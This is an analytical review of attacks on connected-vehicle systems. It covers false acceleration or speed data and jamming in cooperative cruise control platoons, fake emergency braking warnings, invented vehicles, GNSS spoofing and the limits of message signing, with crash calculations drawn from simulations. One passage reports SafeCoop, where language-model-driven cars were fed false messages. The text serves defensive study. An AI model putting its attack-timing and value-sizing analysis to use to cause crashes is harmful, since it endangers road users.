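The radar term is also weak. If the car is a metre too close, the term adds 0.04 m/s² to the commanded braking. When the whole 5-metre gap has closed, it adds 0.2 m/s², which is less than the deceleration of most cars when the driver lifts off the accelerator. By comparison, ACC with a time gap of 1.2 seconds brakes at 0.83 m/s² for every metre per second of closing speed, which it measures itself.

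The weak radar term does no harm when messages are true, because the follower copies each acceleration as it happens, so the gap hardly changes and needs little correction. If the messages are false, only the radar term still reflects the actual position of the car ahead.

### String stability

Engineers test string stability with the transfer function *H*, which relates the variation in a follower's speed to that of the car ahead at each frequency. A line of cars is string stable if |*H*| is at most 1 at every frequency, so that no variation grows from one car to the next.

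Engines and brakes respond with a lag, which Plexe sets to 0.5 seconds. According to Segata and colleagues, the time gap with ACC must be more than twice the lag, so ACC in Plexe needs a gap of more than 1 second.

Segata and colleagues simulated a line of eight cars whose leader varied its speed between 95 and 105 km/h every 5 seconds. With ACC, the variation grew toward the back at a time gap of 0.3 seconds and shrank at 1.2 seconds. The control law and the lag together explain both results, since they give an |*H*| at this frequency of about 1.18 for the shorter gap and 0.70 for the longer one. Over seven followers, a factor of 1.18 increases a variation of ±5 km/h to about ±16 km/h, if the engines can keep up, while a factor of 0.70 reduces it to ±0.4 km/h.

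With CACC, the followers matched the leader closely at a gap of 5 metres, or 0.18 seconds at 100 km/h. ACC with a time gap of 1.2 seconds needs 33 metres at that speed.

Radio messages alone do not guarantee that cars hold a steady speed. Segata and colleagues tried a deliberately crude controller that receives the speed of the car ahead by radio but no acceleration data. The cars kept gaps of 25 metres, but the speeds of some cars at the back swung below 80 and above 120 km/h.

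A string-stable platoon can still crash, according to *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (2025). One reason is that the usual proofs assume a car can brake as hard as the controller requests (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, 2024). In an emergency stop the car may not be able to, and cars near the front can collide even though the disturbance would have died out further back.

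The proofs of string stability also assume that messages are true. A false message from the middle of the platoon creates a new disturbance there, and string stability does not limit its initial size.

### How small an error is enough

We can work out the effect of a falsely reported acceleration from the default values. Suppose a platoon is driving at a steady speed with 5-metre gaps, and one follower reports an acceleration *e* m/s² too high. Everything else it reports is true.

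The car behind it now requests 0.5*e* more acceleration than it should. It moves closer until the radar term cancels the error, which takes 0.5*e*/0.04 = 12.5*e* metres. The speed terms slow the approach, because the follower is now faster than the two cars it compares itself with. After *t* seconds the gap has shrunk by

12.5*e* × [1 − (1 + 0.2*t*) exp(−0.2*t*)] metres.

| Error in the reported acceleration | Gap lost in the end, if nothing is in the way | Contact with the car ahead | Closing speed at contact |
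|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s² | 2.5 m | None | – |
| 0.4 m/s² | 5 m | Only just: 0.5 m left after 20 s | Almost zero |
| 1 m/s² | 12.5 m | After 7 s | 3 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | After 4 s | 7 km/h |

An error of 0.4 m/s² is therefore enough to close the gap, and it is well within the range of accelerations a car might have on a motorway.

A false speed has the same effect. If the car ahead overstates its speed by *w* m/s, the follower ends up 0.3*w*/0.04 = 7.5*w* metres closer. An error of 0.67 m/s (2.4 km/h), which is 2% at 120 km/h, uses up the 5 metres. Tyre wear can change a wheel-based speed reading by a percent or two, so even without an attack, a carmaker could hardly use this law without correcting for such errors.

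The calculation ignores engine lag, but with Plexe's 0.5-second lag included, an error of 1 m/s² still causes contact after about 7 seconds. It also ignores automatic emergency braking, a more important omission. A separate system with its own radar could probably prevent these contacts, because it would have to reduce speed by only a few kilometres an hour. However, it would have to treat 5-metre gaps at motorway speed as normal, which a system designed for ordinary traffic may not do.

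Small errors therefore lead to gentle collisions, at least while the car ahead keeps its speed. If that car brakes after the follower has closed most of the gap, the collision can be much more severe.

### Which false values cause a crash

*Security vulnerabilities of connected vehicle streams and their impact on cooperative driving* (Amoozadeh, Raghuramu and colleagues, 2015) describes an early simulation in which false messages destabilized a line of ten cars, but it does not report a crash. The cars drove in a single lane, and each used messages only from the car directly ahead. When cars came within range of a roadside transmitter, it changed the acceleration in their messages to 6 m/s². The followers' speeds began to oscillate, more strongly toward the back. The attack had the most effect when the cars were already changing speed.

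These simulated cars did not check signatures, but even if they had, a member of the platoon with valid credentials could have sent the same false value about itself.

Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017) give the most thorough comparison of attacks by this insider in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*. They used Plexe to simulate a platoon of eight cars at average speeds from 50 to 150 km/h, with a leader that continually sped up and slowed down. The attacker was one of the followers. An attack by the leader would have been a poor test, since the leader already decides how fast the platoon drives.

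If cars collided, van der Heijden and colleagues recorded the difference in speed at impact, because it is a good predictor of injury. If they did not, the measure was the largest deviation from the intended gap. They compared three controllers:

- The constant spacing controller is the CACC law above, with gaps from 5 to 20 metres.
- The Ploeg controller, which has the name of its lead developer, keeps a gap that grows with speed. In Eclipse SUMO's version the default is 2 metres plus 0.5 seconds of travel. It takes the gap and the speed of the car ahead from radar and only the acceleration from radio.
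- The consensus controller compares a car's position with the positions that other members of the platoon report, including those behind it. It keeps larger gaps and does not use the radar distance at all in Eclipse SUMO's version.

| False value | Constant spacing | Ploeg | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No crashes | No crashes | Crashes at 2 to 9 m/s (7 to 32 km/h) |
| Speed | Crashes | No crashes | No crashes |
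| Acceleration | Fails almost completely | Fails almost completely | No crashes |

The pattern depends almost entirely on which inputs each controller uses. In the position attack, the attacker's reported position moved away from its true position by 3 to 11 metres every second. A car with the consensus controller tried to keep its distance from the reported position, and none of its own measurements could correct the error. The other two controllers do not use reported positions, so the attack did not affect them.

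In the speed attack, the attacker reported a constant speed regardless of its actual speed. This caused crashes only with the constant-spacing controller, the only one that relies on radio for the speed of the car directly ahead. The Ploeg controller also needs that speed but measures it instead. When the reported speed was too low, the result was a large gap rather than a collision.

False acceleration values caused crashes with both controllers that use acceleration data. The Ploeg controller tolerates small errors better. By the same kind of calculation as before, a steady error of *e* m/s² moves the car only about 5*e* metres closer. At 100 km/h its gap is 16 metres, so a steady error of about 3.2 m/s² would close it. But van der Heijden and colleagues tested errors of 10 and 30 m/s², which are large enough to close any of these gaps.

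Large negative values were also dangerous. The car behind the attacker brakes hard for no reason, and the cars behind it may not be able to stop in time. Some of the simulated crashes happened further back than the car directly behind the attacker. Eventually the distance sensor detects that the gap has become too large, and the controller returns to ACC.

The consensus controller may have withstood false accelerations simply because it did not use acceleration. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest instead that it helps to take every car in the platoon into account. They list acceleration among the controller's inputs, but the formula in Eclipse SUMO's current version has no acceleration term. If the 2017 version also lacked one, the controller is a less promising starting point for a secure design than the results suggest, particularly as cars using it crashed when the positions were false.

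Van der Heijden and colleagues chose extreme values to find the worst outcome. No road car accelerates at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, and they expect plausibility checks to catch most of their attacks. To avoid such checks, an attacker has to stay close to believable values. The gap then still closes under the constant spacing law, but more slowly and with a softer impact. Van der Heijden and colleagues did not test attacks that falsify several fields at once. An attacker could make those values agree with one another, which would get them past many checks.

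### When messages stop arriving

Jamming is a cruder attack, but it is just as dangerous for the constant spacing controller. Van der Heijden and colleagues count anything that stops messages from getting through as jamming, such as radio noise or so many messages that the receiver cannot check their signatures in time. An attacker needs no valid credentials to create radio noise. In the simulation, the cars discarded every message from a certain moment on. This is the worst case, since a real jammer would probably miss some messages.

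Jamming is dangerous because the controller, as coded in Eclipse SUMO, keeps using each received value until a new one replaces it. If the last messages before the jamming reported that the leader and the car ahead were accelerating, the follower continues to accelerate long after they have stopped accelerating.

Jamming leaves both acceleration terms in the control law out of date, and their errors add up. If both cars were accelerating at *a* when the jamming began and then return to the speed they had at that moment, the follower moves 25*a* metres closer. An acceleration of only 0.2 m/s² therefore uses up 5 metres of the gap. In Segata and colleagues' version of the scenario, the leader's acceleration peaks at about 1.7 m/s², which would use up even a 20-metre gap.

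If jamming begins while the leader is braking, the follower instead continues to brake and drops back, which is inefficient but keeps it clear of the car ahead.

The leader accelerated for 2.5 seconds in every 5. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that, with constant spacing, an attacker had a window of at least 2 seconds in which jamming would cause a crash. An attacker in the platoon can time the jamming using the acceleration that the leader broadcasts. Even an attacker who started at a random moment would have a good chance of causing a crash in this scenario, though cars on a real motorway spend much more time at a steady speed.

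With constant spacing, the average speed made no difference because the gap was the same at every speed. Larger gaps generally led to softer impacts. When jamming began 2 seconds into the acceleration phase, car 4 hit car 3 at 4.1 m/s (15 km/h) with a 5-metre gap and at 1.8 m/s (7 km/h) with 13 metres. With 20 metres, car 4 avoided car 3, but car 5 then hit car 4 at 3.6 m/s (13 km/h). Van der Heijden and colleagues recorded only the first collision in each run because Plexe could not simulate pile-ups reliably. These figures may therefore understate the total damage.

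The Ploeg controller did better but still had some crashes. Only one of its inputs goes out of date, and its gap grows with speed. By the calculation above, an outdated acceleration of 1.7 m/s² shortens the gap by about 8.7 metres. At 100 km/h that leaves 7 metres, but at 50 km/h the full gap is only 8.9 metres. The consensus controller crashed only when the jamming started late in the acceleration phase, and van der Heijden and colleagues left explaining why to future work.

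Jamming can also hide real braking. Suppose a platoon with constant spacing is driving steadily when the messages stop, and the car ahead then brakes at 3.5 m/s². The follower still uses the last data it received, which give the old speed and an acceleration of zero for the car ahead. Only the radar term responds, with at most 0.2 m/s² of braking, and the cars collide after about 1.7 seconds with a speed difference of roughly 21 km/h. Pezzano and colleagues calculated 55 km/h for a truck with a 35-metre gap. The speed difference is smaller here because it has less time to build up, but a driver or an emergency braking system also has less time to prevent the impact.

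Amoozadeh and colleagues found a much milder effect from jamming. Their ten cars switched to ACC when messages stopped arriving, and the gaps at 20 m/s grew from 16 to 26 metres. Those gaps are consistent with time gaps of 0.7 and 1.2 seconds, plus 2 metres in each case. The cars then responded more slowly to speed changes, but they did not collide. They were 16 metres apart when they switched, and a car following at 5 metres would have much less room if the car ahead braked at that moment.

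Losing only some of the messages is less serious. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite a study by Alipour-Fanid and others in which a drone above the platoon jammed some of the messages. With this jamming, CACC was string stable at a time gap of 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for ACC. The jamming had the most effect near the first vehicle.

### False messages in wider traffic

Platoons also exchange messages about which vehicles may join, leave or lead. In *Application level attacks on Connected Vehicle Protocols*, Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues examined how an attacker with a valid certificate could exploit the protocol that Amoozadeh and others had developed for these messages. They found that a false claim of membership could make a platoon accelerate to its maximum speed to catch up with another far ahead. It could also make a platoon join one in a different lane, because the protocol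 neither exchanged nor checked lane numbers. If the leader stopped communicating, they wrote, the followers would "drive aimlessly".

In these cases the control law may work perfectly, but the cars follow the wrong vehicle, or follow the right one at a dangerous speed, so better protection of the speed and acceleration values would not help.

More recent simulations also cover ordinary traffic. Gaber and colleagues simulated 1,870 vehicles. One in five sent false messages, and 150 others adjusted their speed to the messages they received. In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind it, which was barely moving, accelerated and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). Any working radar would have detected the stationary car, but the car-following application did not use radar. Gaber and colleagues had also switched off the simulator's check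 for a safe following speed while the application was in control.

In a simulation by Gaber and colleagues, there were 66 collisions when all messages were true, 105 with false speeds and related values, and 62 with false accelerations. They ran one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so the four fewer collisions with false accelerations mean little and don't show that such messages are harmless or helpful. The 66 collisions without any attack also suggest that the simulated cars crash too easily. Of the 105 collisions, 17 involved a car that was following a command based on a false message at the time. The increase of 39 collisions with false speeds and related values is large enough to take seriously, but the exact number is unreliable.

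Collision counts can also understate the effect of false messages. When vehicles reported false lengths and widths, collisions stayed at 66, but encounters less than 1.5 seconds from a collision rose from 794 to 861.

The effect of a false message can spread through true ones. In another sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and car A behind it began to move. Car A then truthfully reported its own movement, which made car B start to move about a second after the false message. Car B could have checked every message it acted on and found nothing false. Car A would have had to reject the original message to prevent car B from reacting.

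Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, simulated six attacks on electric and combustion cars on a ring road. The electric cars kept steadier speeds and gaps and recovered faster. Most studies simulate only one type of car, so this is useful evidence that the drivetrain affects the outcome. But the cars used ACC, and most of the attacks alter values such as the gap and relative speed, which an ordinary ACC car measures with its radar. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not represent real attacks.

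### Controllers that limit the effect of false data

The results with the Ploeg controller suggest using radar instead of a message wherever radar can measure the same thing. Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Controller Realizations against False Data Injections in Cooperative Driving*, turn this into a general method. They rewrite a CACC controller in different forms that all produce the same driving behaviour when the inputs are true. Each form may need a different combination of sensors, so a false value affects some forms more than others. They then calculate which combination limits the effect most. In their simulations, this made the platoon more robust without having to detect the attack. However, the cars still need messages about intended braking to drive very close together.

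Another approach is to estimate the false part of a message and subtract it. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, give each car an estimator for every radio link. They prove that the platoon's errors stay within a fixed limit even if the false value grows without bound, as long as it changes at a limited rate. Whether this prevents a collision depends on how large the limit is compared with the gap between cars. A 3-metre error is harmless with a 30-metre gap, but it could reduce a 5-metre gap to 2 metres. Eslami and Yu prove string stability only for a platoon that is not under attack.

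Lyons and colleagues restrict what messages can make the car do. Their controller combines ACC, which needs no messages, with a radio term that copies the acceleration of the car ahead. They limit the radio term based on the current gap and speeds, so that the car can still avoid a collision by braking, whatever the message contains.

To test it, they simulated 11 vehicles at 90 km/h with 6-metre gaps and replaced every acceleration message with a false value. At the end of each run, the lead vehicle made an emergency stop. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per controller with a constant false value. The predictive controllers plan a short time ahead. Another group designed the robust controller to withstand false data.

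| Controller | Collision-free during the attack | Collision-free when the leader brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive, planning 2 seconds ahead | 91% | 8% |
| Predictive, planning 1 second ahead | 100% | 54% |
| Robust | 100% | 0% |
| Lyons and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four controllers looked perfectly safe until the leader braked, so a test that ends before anyone brakes hard can be very misleading. The robust controller's 0% should be read with some care. According to Lyons and colleagues, an emergency stop demands more braking than its design allows for, and a long enough platoon would collide in any case. There was no comparison run with true messages, so the figures do not separate the effect of the attack from that of the emergency stop.

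The guarantee for the controller by Lyons and colleagues also depends on two assumptions, that the radar is reliable and that all the vehicles can brake equally hard. The second would be a problem in a platoon that mixes loaded and empty trucks, although Lyons and colleagues write that the method does not strictly require it.

They also tried the controller on four small robot cars, which drove at about 1 m/s with half a metre between them. The leader's false messages switched between full acceleration and full braking every 5 seconds. The robot behind it moved closer and dropped back but never hit it, even with attack detection switched off. By changing the gap this way, an attacker could take away much of the benefit of driving in a platoon without causing a crash.

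## False emergency warnings and vehicles that do not exist

A single message can set off an emergency braking warning, and the receiving car has a fraction of a second to determine whether the message is relevant. Cooperative cruise control acts on a steady stream of messages, so a small false value has time to build up into a large error.

### From message to warning or braking

5GAA is an association of carmakers, suppliers and telecoms companies. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions Report* (2021) describes how an emergency braking warning works:

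1. The sending car detects hard braking from its pedal, its brakes or the change in its speed. The North American threshold is 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s².
2. It broadcasts the time and its position, direction and speed. In Europe it also states how long the message stays valid.
3. The receiving car checks whether the event is relevant. It can ignore a sender that is behind it, on the opposite carriageway or several lanes away, and a message that has expired. It may also skip the warning if its driver is already braking.
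4. If the event is relevant, the car alerts the driver with a sound, a symbol or a vibration.
5. In some designs the car can also brake. It first gives the driver a short time to respond, then steps in if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently.

The relevance check is difficult even with honest senders, because the receiving car has to work out which lane each vehicle is in. Prototype equipment that NHTSA tested on trucks had some trouble on curved roads and continued to alert drivers who were already responding.

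The relevance check does not establish whether the event happened, so a false message passes if it places the braking in the right lane a short way ahead. A true message with a wrong position may fail the check, and then the driver gets no warning.

Step 5 matters most for hazards that the car's own sensors cannot detect. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) studies an automatic emergency brake that also uses radio data about vehicles hidden behind an obstruction. Such a system could prevent crashes that radar alone cannot, but it cannot check a message about a hidden vehicle against its own measurements.

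### False alarms

A false alarm mainly endangers the people behind the car that receives it, who may have to react if it brakes suddenly. The driver can often prevent this by looking at the road before braking.

*Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (2024) tested how 32 people in a driving simulator reacted to a false emergency warning. Each was following a slower car when a warning in Volkswagen's design reported that this car was braking hard. Only two drivers braked. More than two thirds took their foot off the accelerator and waited.

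That is reassuring, but the drivers could see the car ahead, and they had good weather, little traffic and nothing to distract them. 5GAA cites two older experiments in which a leading car switched on its brake lights without slowing down. Up to 55% of the following drivers braked in one experiment and up to 84% in the other. Drivers know and trust brake lights and may come to treat V2V warnings the same way.

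Jenness, Benedick and Huey, in *Familiarity and Distraction Affect Drivers' Responses to In-Vehicle Warnings*, tested emergency braking warnings in traffic on an Interstate highway. As their title indicates, drivers' responses depended on whether they were familiar with the warning and whether they were distracted. The simulator drivers were undistracted and had no experience with V2V, so their results may not carry over to everyday driving.

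### Invented vehicles

An attacker can also report a vehicle that does not exist, often called a ghost vehicle. If the reported position is behind a bend or a lorry, the driver cannot check the warning by looking.

Another part of the simulator study suggests how drivers would respond. A broken-down car stood out of sight around a bend, and 16 of the 32 drivers received a true warning 250 metres before it. Eleven of them braked at the first warning, two eased off the accelerator and three did not react. The warned drivers passed the car at 49 km/h on average, compared with 81 km/h for the drivers without a warning.

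These drivers could not have told a false warning from a real one until they reached the bend. Their response is therefore a better guide to the effect of a warning about a nonexistent vehicle than the finding that two of 32 drivers braked for a car they could see.

A false warning again puts the people behind the braking car at risk. The risk is modest with 250 metres of warning, because slowing from 100 to 49 km/h over that distance requires a deceleration of only about 1.2 m/s². A nonexistent vehicle reported 60 metres ahead would require much harder braking. If the car brakes automatically, the driver also has to decide whether to override it without knowing whether the road is clear.

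### Missed and late alarms

If an alarm is missing, the car that should have received it may hit the vehicle ahead, especially if its driver has come to rely on the warnings. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that drivers recognised hazards later when the alarm failed to sound, and that excessive trust in the system led to significant delays. During jamming, a driver who relies on V2V can therefore be worse off than one who never had it.

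A delayed warning is useful only if it arrives before the driver can see the braking. In the motorway example, the van starts to slow about a second after the front car, so a warning delayed by more than a second adds almost nothing.

High speeds leave even less time for delay. 5GAA reproduces requirements from Ford and Continental for a car travelling at 180 km/h that approaches another travelling at 90 km/h on a wet road. The faster car needs the warning 360 metres away if its driver brakes, or 290 metres away if the car brakes automatically. It travels 5 metres during every tenth of a second of delay.

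A message that arrives very late can also cause a false alarm, because the braking it reports may be over. The message's validity time is meant to prevent this, but the sender sets it, so an attacker can choose a long one. If the field is missing, the European format uses a default of 600 seconds.

### Alarms that drivers stop believing

Repeated false alarms endanger the people in the receiving car in the next real emergency, which may come weeks later and far from the attacker. Abe and colleagues found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. In the 2024 simulator study, just over half of the drivers said they would switch the system off if false alarms were frequent, which would leave them with no warnings at all.

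The effect of false alarms on drivers depends on the apparent reason for them as well as their number. In *Cooperative warning systems*, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) gave some of the 80 drivers in a simulator study a system that was right only 60% of the time. Drivers complied less after audible false alarms that had no apparent reason, but not after unnecessary alarms for which they could see a plausible reason.

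This is a particular problem for V2V, because even a true warning may be about something the driver never sees. If a car brakes briefly and the van behind it does not need to, the warning will seem false to the driver behind the van.

Drivers may lose patience with false warnings even without an attack. NHTSA evaluated V2V warnings in a large field trial, in which 293 people drove cars with retrofitted equipment for a year each and 127 others drove cars with built-in systems. The warnings worked on real roads, but the systems needed to get better at telling imminent threats from normal driving.

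### How 5GAA rated the emergency braking warning

A 5GAA hazard analysis treats the sending and receiving cars as one system. It assumes a busy road with traffic moving at about 60 mph (97 km/h), good weather, and alert drivers who are familiar with the warning. The table gives its main ratings.

| Failure | Exposure | Severity | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking message not sent, or sent too late | E1–E2 | S2–S3 | C3 | QM to B |
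| Real braking reported at the wrong position | E1–E2 | S2–S3 | C3 | QM to B |
| Braking reported although there was none | E4 | S2–S3 | C3 | C to D |
| Other event reported as emergency braking; driver responds | E4 | S2 | C2 | B |
| Other event reported as emergency braking; car may brake by itself | E4 | S2 | C3 | C |

5GAA derived two safety goals from these hazards. The first is to avoid or mitigate unintended braking when other vehicles are following. The second is to avoid or mitigate failures to brake when needed.

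Missed warnings are rated lower than false ones mainly because emergency braking is rare, while cars often have another car close behind them. Like other ratings based on exposure, this one holds only for random faults.

5GAA analysed only the last two rows in detail and describes the other ratings as indicative. Those two rows concern an error in the code that identifies the type of event. In Europe, a traffic jam warning has almost the same format as an emergency braking warning, so one wrong code could turn a frequent, harmless message into an emergency braking warning. To the receiving car, this is the same as a report of braking that never happened. The rating in the third row is higher because of the more detailed analysis, not because the hazard is different.

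#### The worked example

Three cars, A, B and C, drive in that order at 60 mph. Car A falsely reports emergency braking. Car B receives the message and brakes at 4.6 m/s². Car C has no V2V and follows 0.9 seconds, or 24 metres, behind Car B. Its driver brakes just as hard as Car B but starts 1.4 seconds later.

Car C would need 13 metres more than it has. 5GAA calculates an impact at 38 km/h and chooses severity S2. However, the calculation assumes that Car B is already standing still. On 5GAA's own figures, Car C reaches it after 4.5 seconds, when Car B is still moving at about 22 km/h. If both cars brake at *a* and the second starts *d* seconds later, the difference in speed at impact is

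*a* × *d* = 4.6 × 1.375 ≈ 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

If that lowered the severity to S1, the two detailed ratings would drop to A and B. But a car that brakes by itself may brake harder than this. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², the difference would be about 40 km/h, close to 5GAA's figure. 5GAA's ASIL C rating therefore looks reasonable for automatic emergency braking, while ASIL B may be one level too high for a driver who brakes moderately.

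A different controllability class could instead raise the ASIL. 5GAA chose C2 for the warning because the driver of Car B can see that Car A is not slowing down and can ease off the brake. If the message reports an invented vehicle around a bend, the driver has no such clue. If controllability were rated C3 and the other classes stayed the same, even a function that only warns would get ASIL C.

The E4 rating for exposure is also uncertain. 5GAA multiplies the share of driving on fast roads (65%), the share of that at over 60 mph (82%) and the share of following time with gaps under 0.9 seconds (41%) to get 22%. This must still be multiplied by the share of driving time a car spends following another, which 5GAA does not know. The result stays above the 10% needed for E4 only if that share is more than about 46%, which is likely on a busy motorway but not on an empty one.

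#### Why the two safety goals conflict

To avoid unintended braking, 5GAA suggests that the receiving car look for confirmation, for instance from radar or other cars' messages, before it warns the driver. But confirmation takes time and may never come. 5GAA points out that a car that waits for its own sensors loses much of the benefit of V2V, which is early warning of things out of sight.

The alternative is to trust the message and develop both cars' systems to a higher ASIL. No V2V standard or law required senders to do this, and 5GAA concluded in 2021 that the V2V systems of the time could not support a safety-critical function. It proposed labelling each value in a message with the ASIL for which it is suitable. The labels would help the receiver allow for ordinary faults, but an insider attacker could attach the same label to a false value.

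### False messages in simulated traffic

5GAA analysed one message between a few cars, while Gaber and colleagues simulated false messages in a whole road network. Their 76 types of attack fall into nine groups. They ran the same traffic once without an attack, once for each group and once with all groups together. In every attack run, the same 374 of the 1,870 vehicles were attackers.

In the table, a speed request counts if it was based on an attacked message and the car acted on it. A collision counts as linked if either car was following such a request at the time, though the request may not have caused it.

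| What the attackers falsified (types of attack) | Speed requests | Collisions | Linked collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position, or messages withheld (5) | 33 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed and related motion (7) | 3,925 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration (6) | 1,125 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate (19) | 221 | 75 | 0 |
| Length and width (18) | 1,194 | 66 | 0 |
| Old messages sent again (3) | 229 | 61 | 0 |
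| Message rate, including flooding (3) | 1,316 | 65 | 0 |
| Identities, including invented vehicles (7) | 1,073 | 76 | 7 |
| Emergency braking and intersection data (8) | 211 | 60 | 1 |
| All groups together (76) | 514 | 66 | 7 |

The four groups without a linked collision had totals of 61 to 75 collisions, although no car in those collisions was acting on a false message at the time. Some of that variation may be an indirect effect of the attacks, but much of it could be chance, since a small change early on can alter all the traffic that follows. The total of 105 collisions with false speeds is well above this range. The total of 76 with false identities and invented vehicles is only just above it, so the seven linked collisions there are better evidence of harm than the total.

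All the attacks together caused no more collisions than no attack at all, probably because Gaber and colleagues spread the same 374 attackers over all 76 types, or about five for each. Only around 34 of them would then have falsified speed and related motion, compared with all 374 in the run that tested only that group of attacks.

The results show little about false emergency braking warnings because cars acted on only five emergency braking requests based on attacked messages in the run aimed at safety applications, and on two in the combined run.

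All the totals come from a single scenario with fixed random seeds and without the simulator's safe-speed check, so they may not apply to real roads. Gaber and colleagues also switched off message security. This matters mainly for invented vehicles, because each one would need valid credentials if security were on.

#### How true messages spread a false one

In the combined run, car A reacted to a false message, and car B then reacted to car A's truthful message. Car B's reaction was stronger than car A's. Car A's software requested a speed of 1.16 m/s, and car B's requested 2.79 m/s.

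Emergency braking could spread in the same way, and two of 5GAA's proposals would make this easier. One is that a car that brakes hard because of a warning should send its own emergency braking message to alert the drivers behind it. The other is that a receiver should look for confirmation in other cars' braking messages. If car A brakes for a false message and truthfully reports its own braking, car B has two reports that appear to confirm each other. Confirmation from other cars is useful only if they did not all react to the same message.

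### False data in shared perception

With collective perception messages, an attacker can invent or hide other road users as well as lie about their own vehicle. But sharing perception data does help cars detect what is around them. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) tested this at a roundabout with simulated and real vehicles. One car alone correctly identified 82% of the occupied space in its view of the road, while six cars that shared their data identified 94%.

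The method divides the road into cells and combines the cars' reports to estimate the probability that each cell is occupied. Suppose the starting probability is 50% and each car's report is right 90% of the time. Each report of "occupied" multiplies the odds by 9, and each report of "free" divides them by 9. If one honest car reports a pedestrian and one attacker reports an empty cell, the probability returns to 50%. If the attacker uses two identities to report the cell as empty, the probability falls to 10%.

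The calculation assumes that the reports are independent, which is untrue if one attacker sends several of them. Conflicting reports do at least make the estimate for that cell less certain.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on cars that describe their surroundings to each other in ordinary language. Four simulated cars, each controlled by a small OpenAI language model, drove through 32 difficult scenarios. The driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for collisions and other errors.

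| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, no attack | 55.94% | 72.07% | 0.51 |
| No sharing | 34.72% | 55.71% | 1.04 |
| Messages lost | 39.60% | 58.02% | 1.49 |
| Messages delayed or repeated | 42.30% | 58.08% | 0.58 |
| False content | 30.31% | 42.63% | 0.55 |
| False content, with defence | 51.27% | 62.53% | 0.49 |

When messages contained false content, the cars scored lower than if they had shared nothing, mostly because they left routes unfinished. Vehicle collisions hardly rose. Lost messages affected the score less but almost tripled vehicle collisions, so missing data was the bigger safety problem in this experiment.

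The defence checks messages against what the receiving car itself detects and against other cars' messages, and it restored most of the lost score. The cars did not drive well even without an attack, and current models are far more capable, so the comparison between conditions is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Tests on real equipment and the search for crashes

Researchers have also deceived commercial V2V equipment. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues sent false satellite positioning signals to a vehicle radio unit made by Commsignia (*GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, 2026). The unit broadcast awareness messages with a false position and speed, which a roadside unit received. In three tests, the false signals simulated driving at 90, 145 and 200 km/h.

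The attacker in this case does not need to be an insider, because the deceived unit produces the false messages itself and, if it signs its messages, signs these too. Other cars receive valid reports of a car where there is none, so the effect is similar to that of an invented vehicle.

Jiménez and colleagues write that the system did not detect the attack. A simple plausibility check could reject the messages, because they contained accelerations of almost 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. A false track that began more smoothly would be harder to notice. The tests ended at the roadside unit, so they do not show whether a car would have warned its driver or braked.

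There appears to be no public record of a road crash caused by an attack on V2V. 5GAA, Gaber et al. and Jiménez et al. do not mention one. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely to cause crashes, because few cars have V2V and most of those that do only warn the driver.

Investigators could also miss that a false warning caused a crash. According to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, without witnesses they cannot prove that a car displayed a V2V warning. Without that proof, a driver who braked for a false warning looks the same as one who braked for no reason. The study recommends that cars store these warnings in the event data recorder, which keeps data from the moments around a crash.

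## What a signed message tells the receiver

In some of the simulations described so far, cars acted on messages from anyone who could transmit them. Transmitting is easy, because European V2V messages are ordinary Wi-Fi packets. Misell (2026) notes in *All Cars Are Broadcasting* that a cheap microcontroller can send them. Real cars therefore sign their messages digitally, and a receiver discards any message whose signature fails the check. This blocks senders without valid credentials, but a car that has them can still sign a false report.

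### How cars sign and check a message

A digital signature needs two matching keys, which are long numbers. The sender keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate the signature from the message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. If even one digit of the message changes on the way, the check fails.

The receiver also has to check that the public key belongs to a legitimate sender. It does this with a certificate, a short file in which an authority confirms the key with its own signature. According to *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures* (Wille, Skytterholm and Meland, 2025), certificates also list what the sender may transmit, which can depend on the vehicle's role. For example, an ordinary car's certificate would not allow it to send the warning that an ambulance sends when approaching.

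When the front car brakes hard in the motorway example, the process is roughly this:

1. The front car adds the current time to its emergency braking message and signs the two together.
2. It broadcasts the message with the signature and its certificate.
3. The second car checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, has not expired and covers this type of message.
4. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
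5. It compares the time stamp with its own clock and discards the message if it is too old.
6. The driver assistance function decides whether the event is relevant and whether to warn the driver.

If any of the checks in steps 3 to 5 fails, the driver gets no warning, even if the front car really is braking.

Europe and North America share the basic format, IEEE 1609.2, but many of their other standards differ. The table lists the main standards as of 2026. ETSI is the European standards body for telecommunications, and SAE is an American engineering association.

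| | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Format of signatures and certificates | ETSI TS 103 097, based on IEEE 1609.2 | IEEE 1609.2 |
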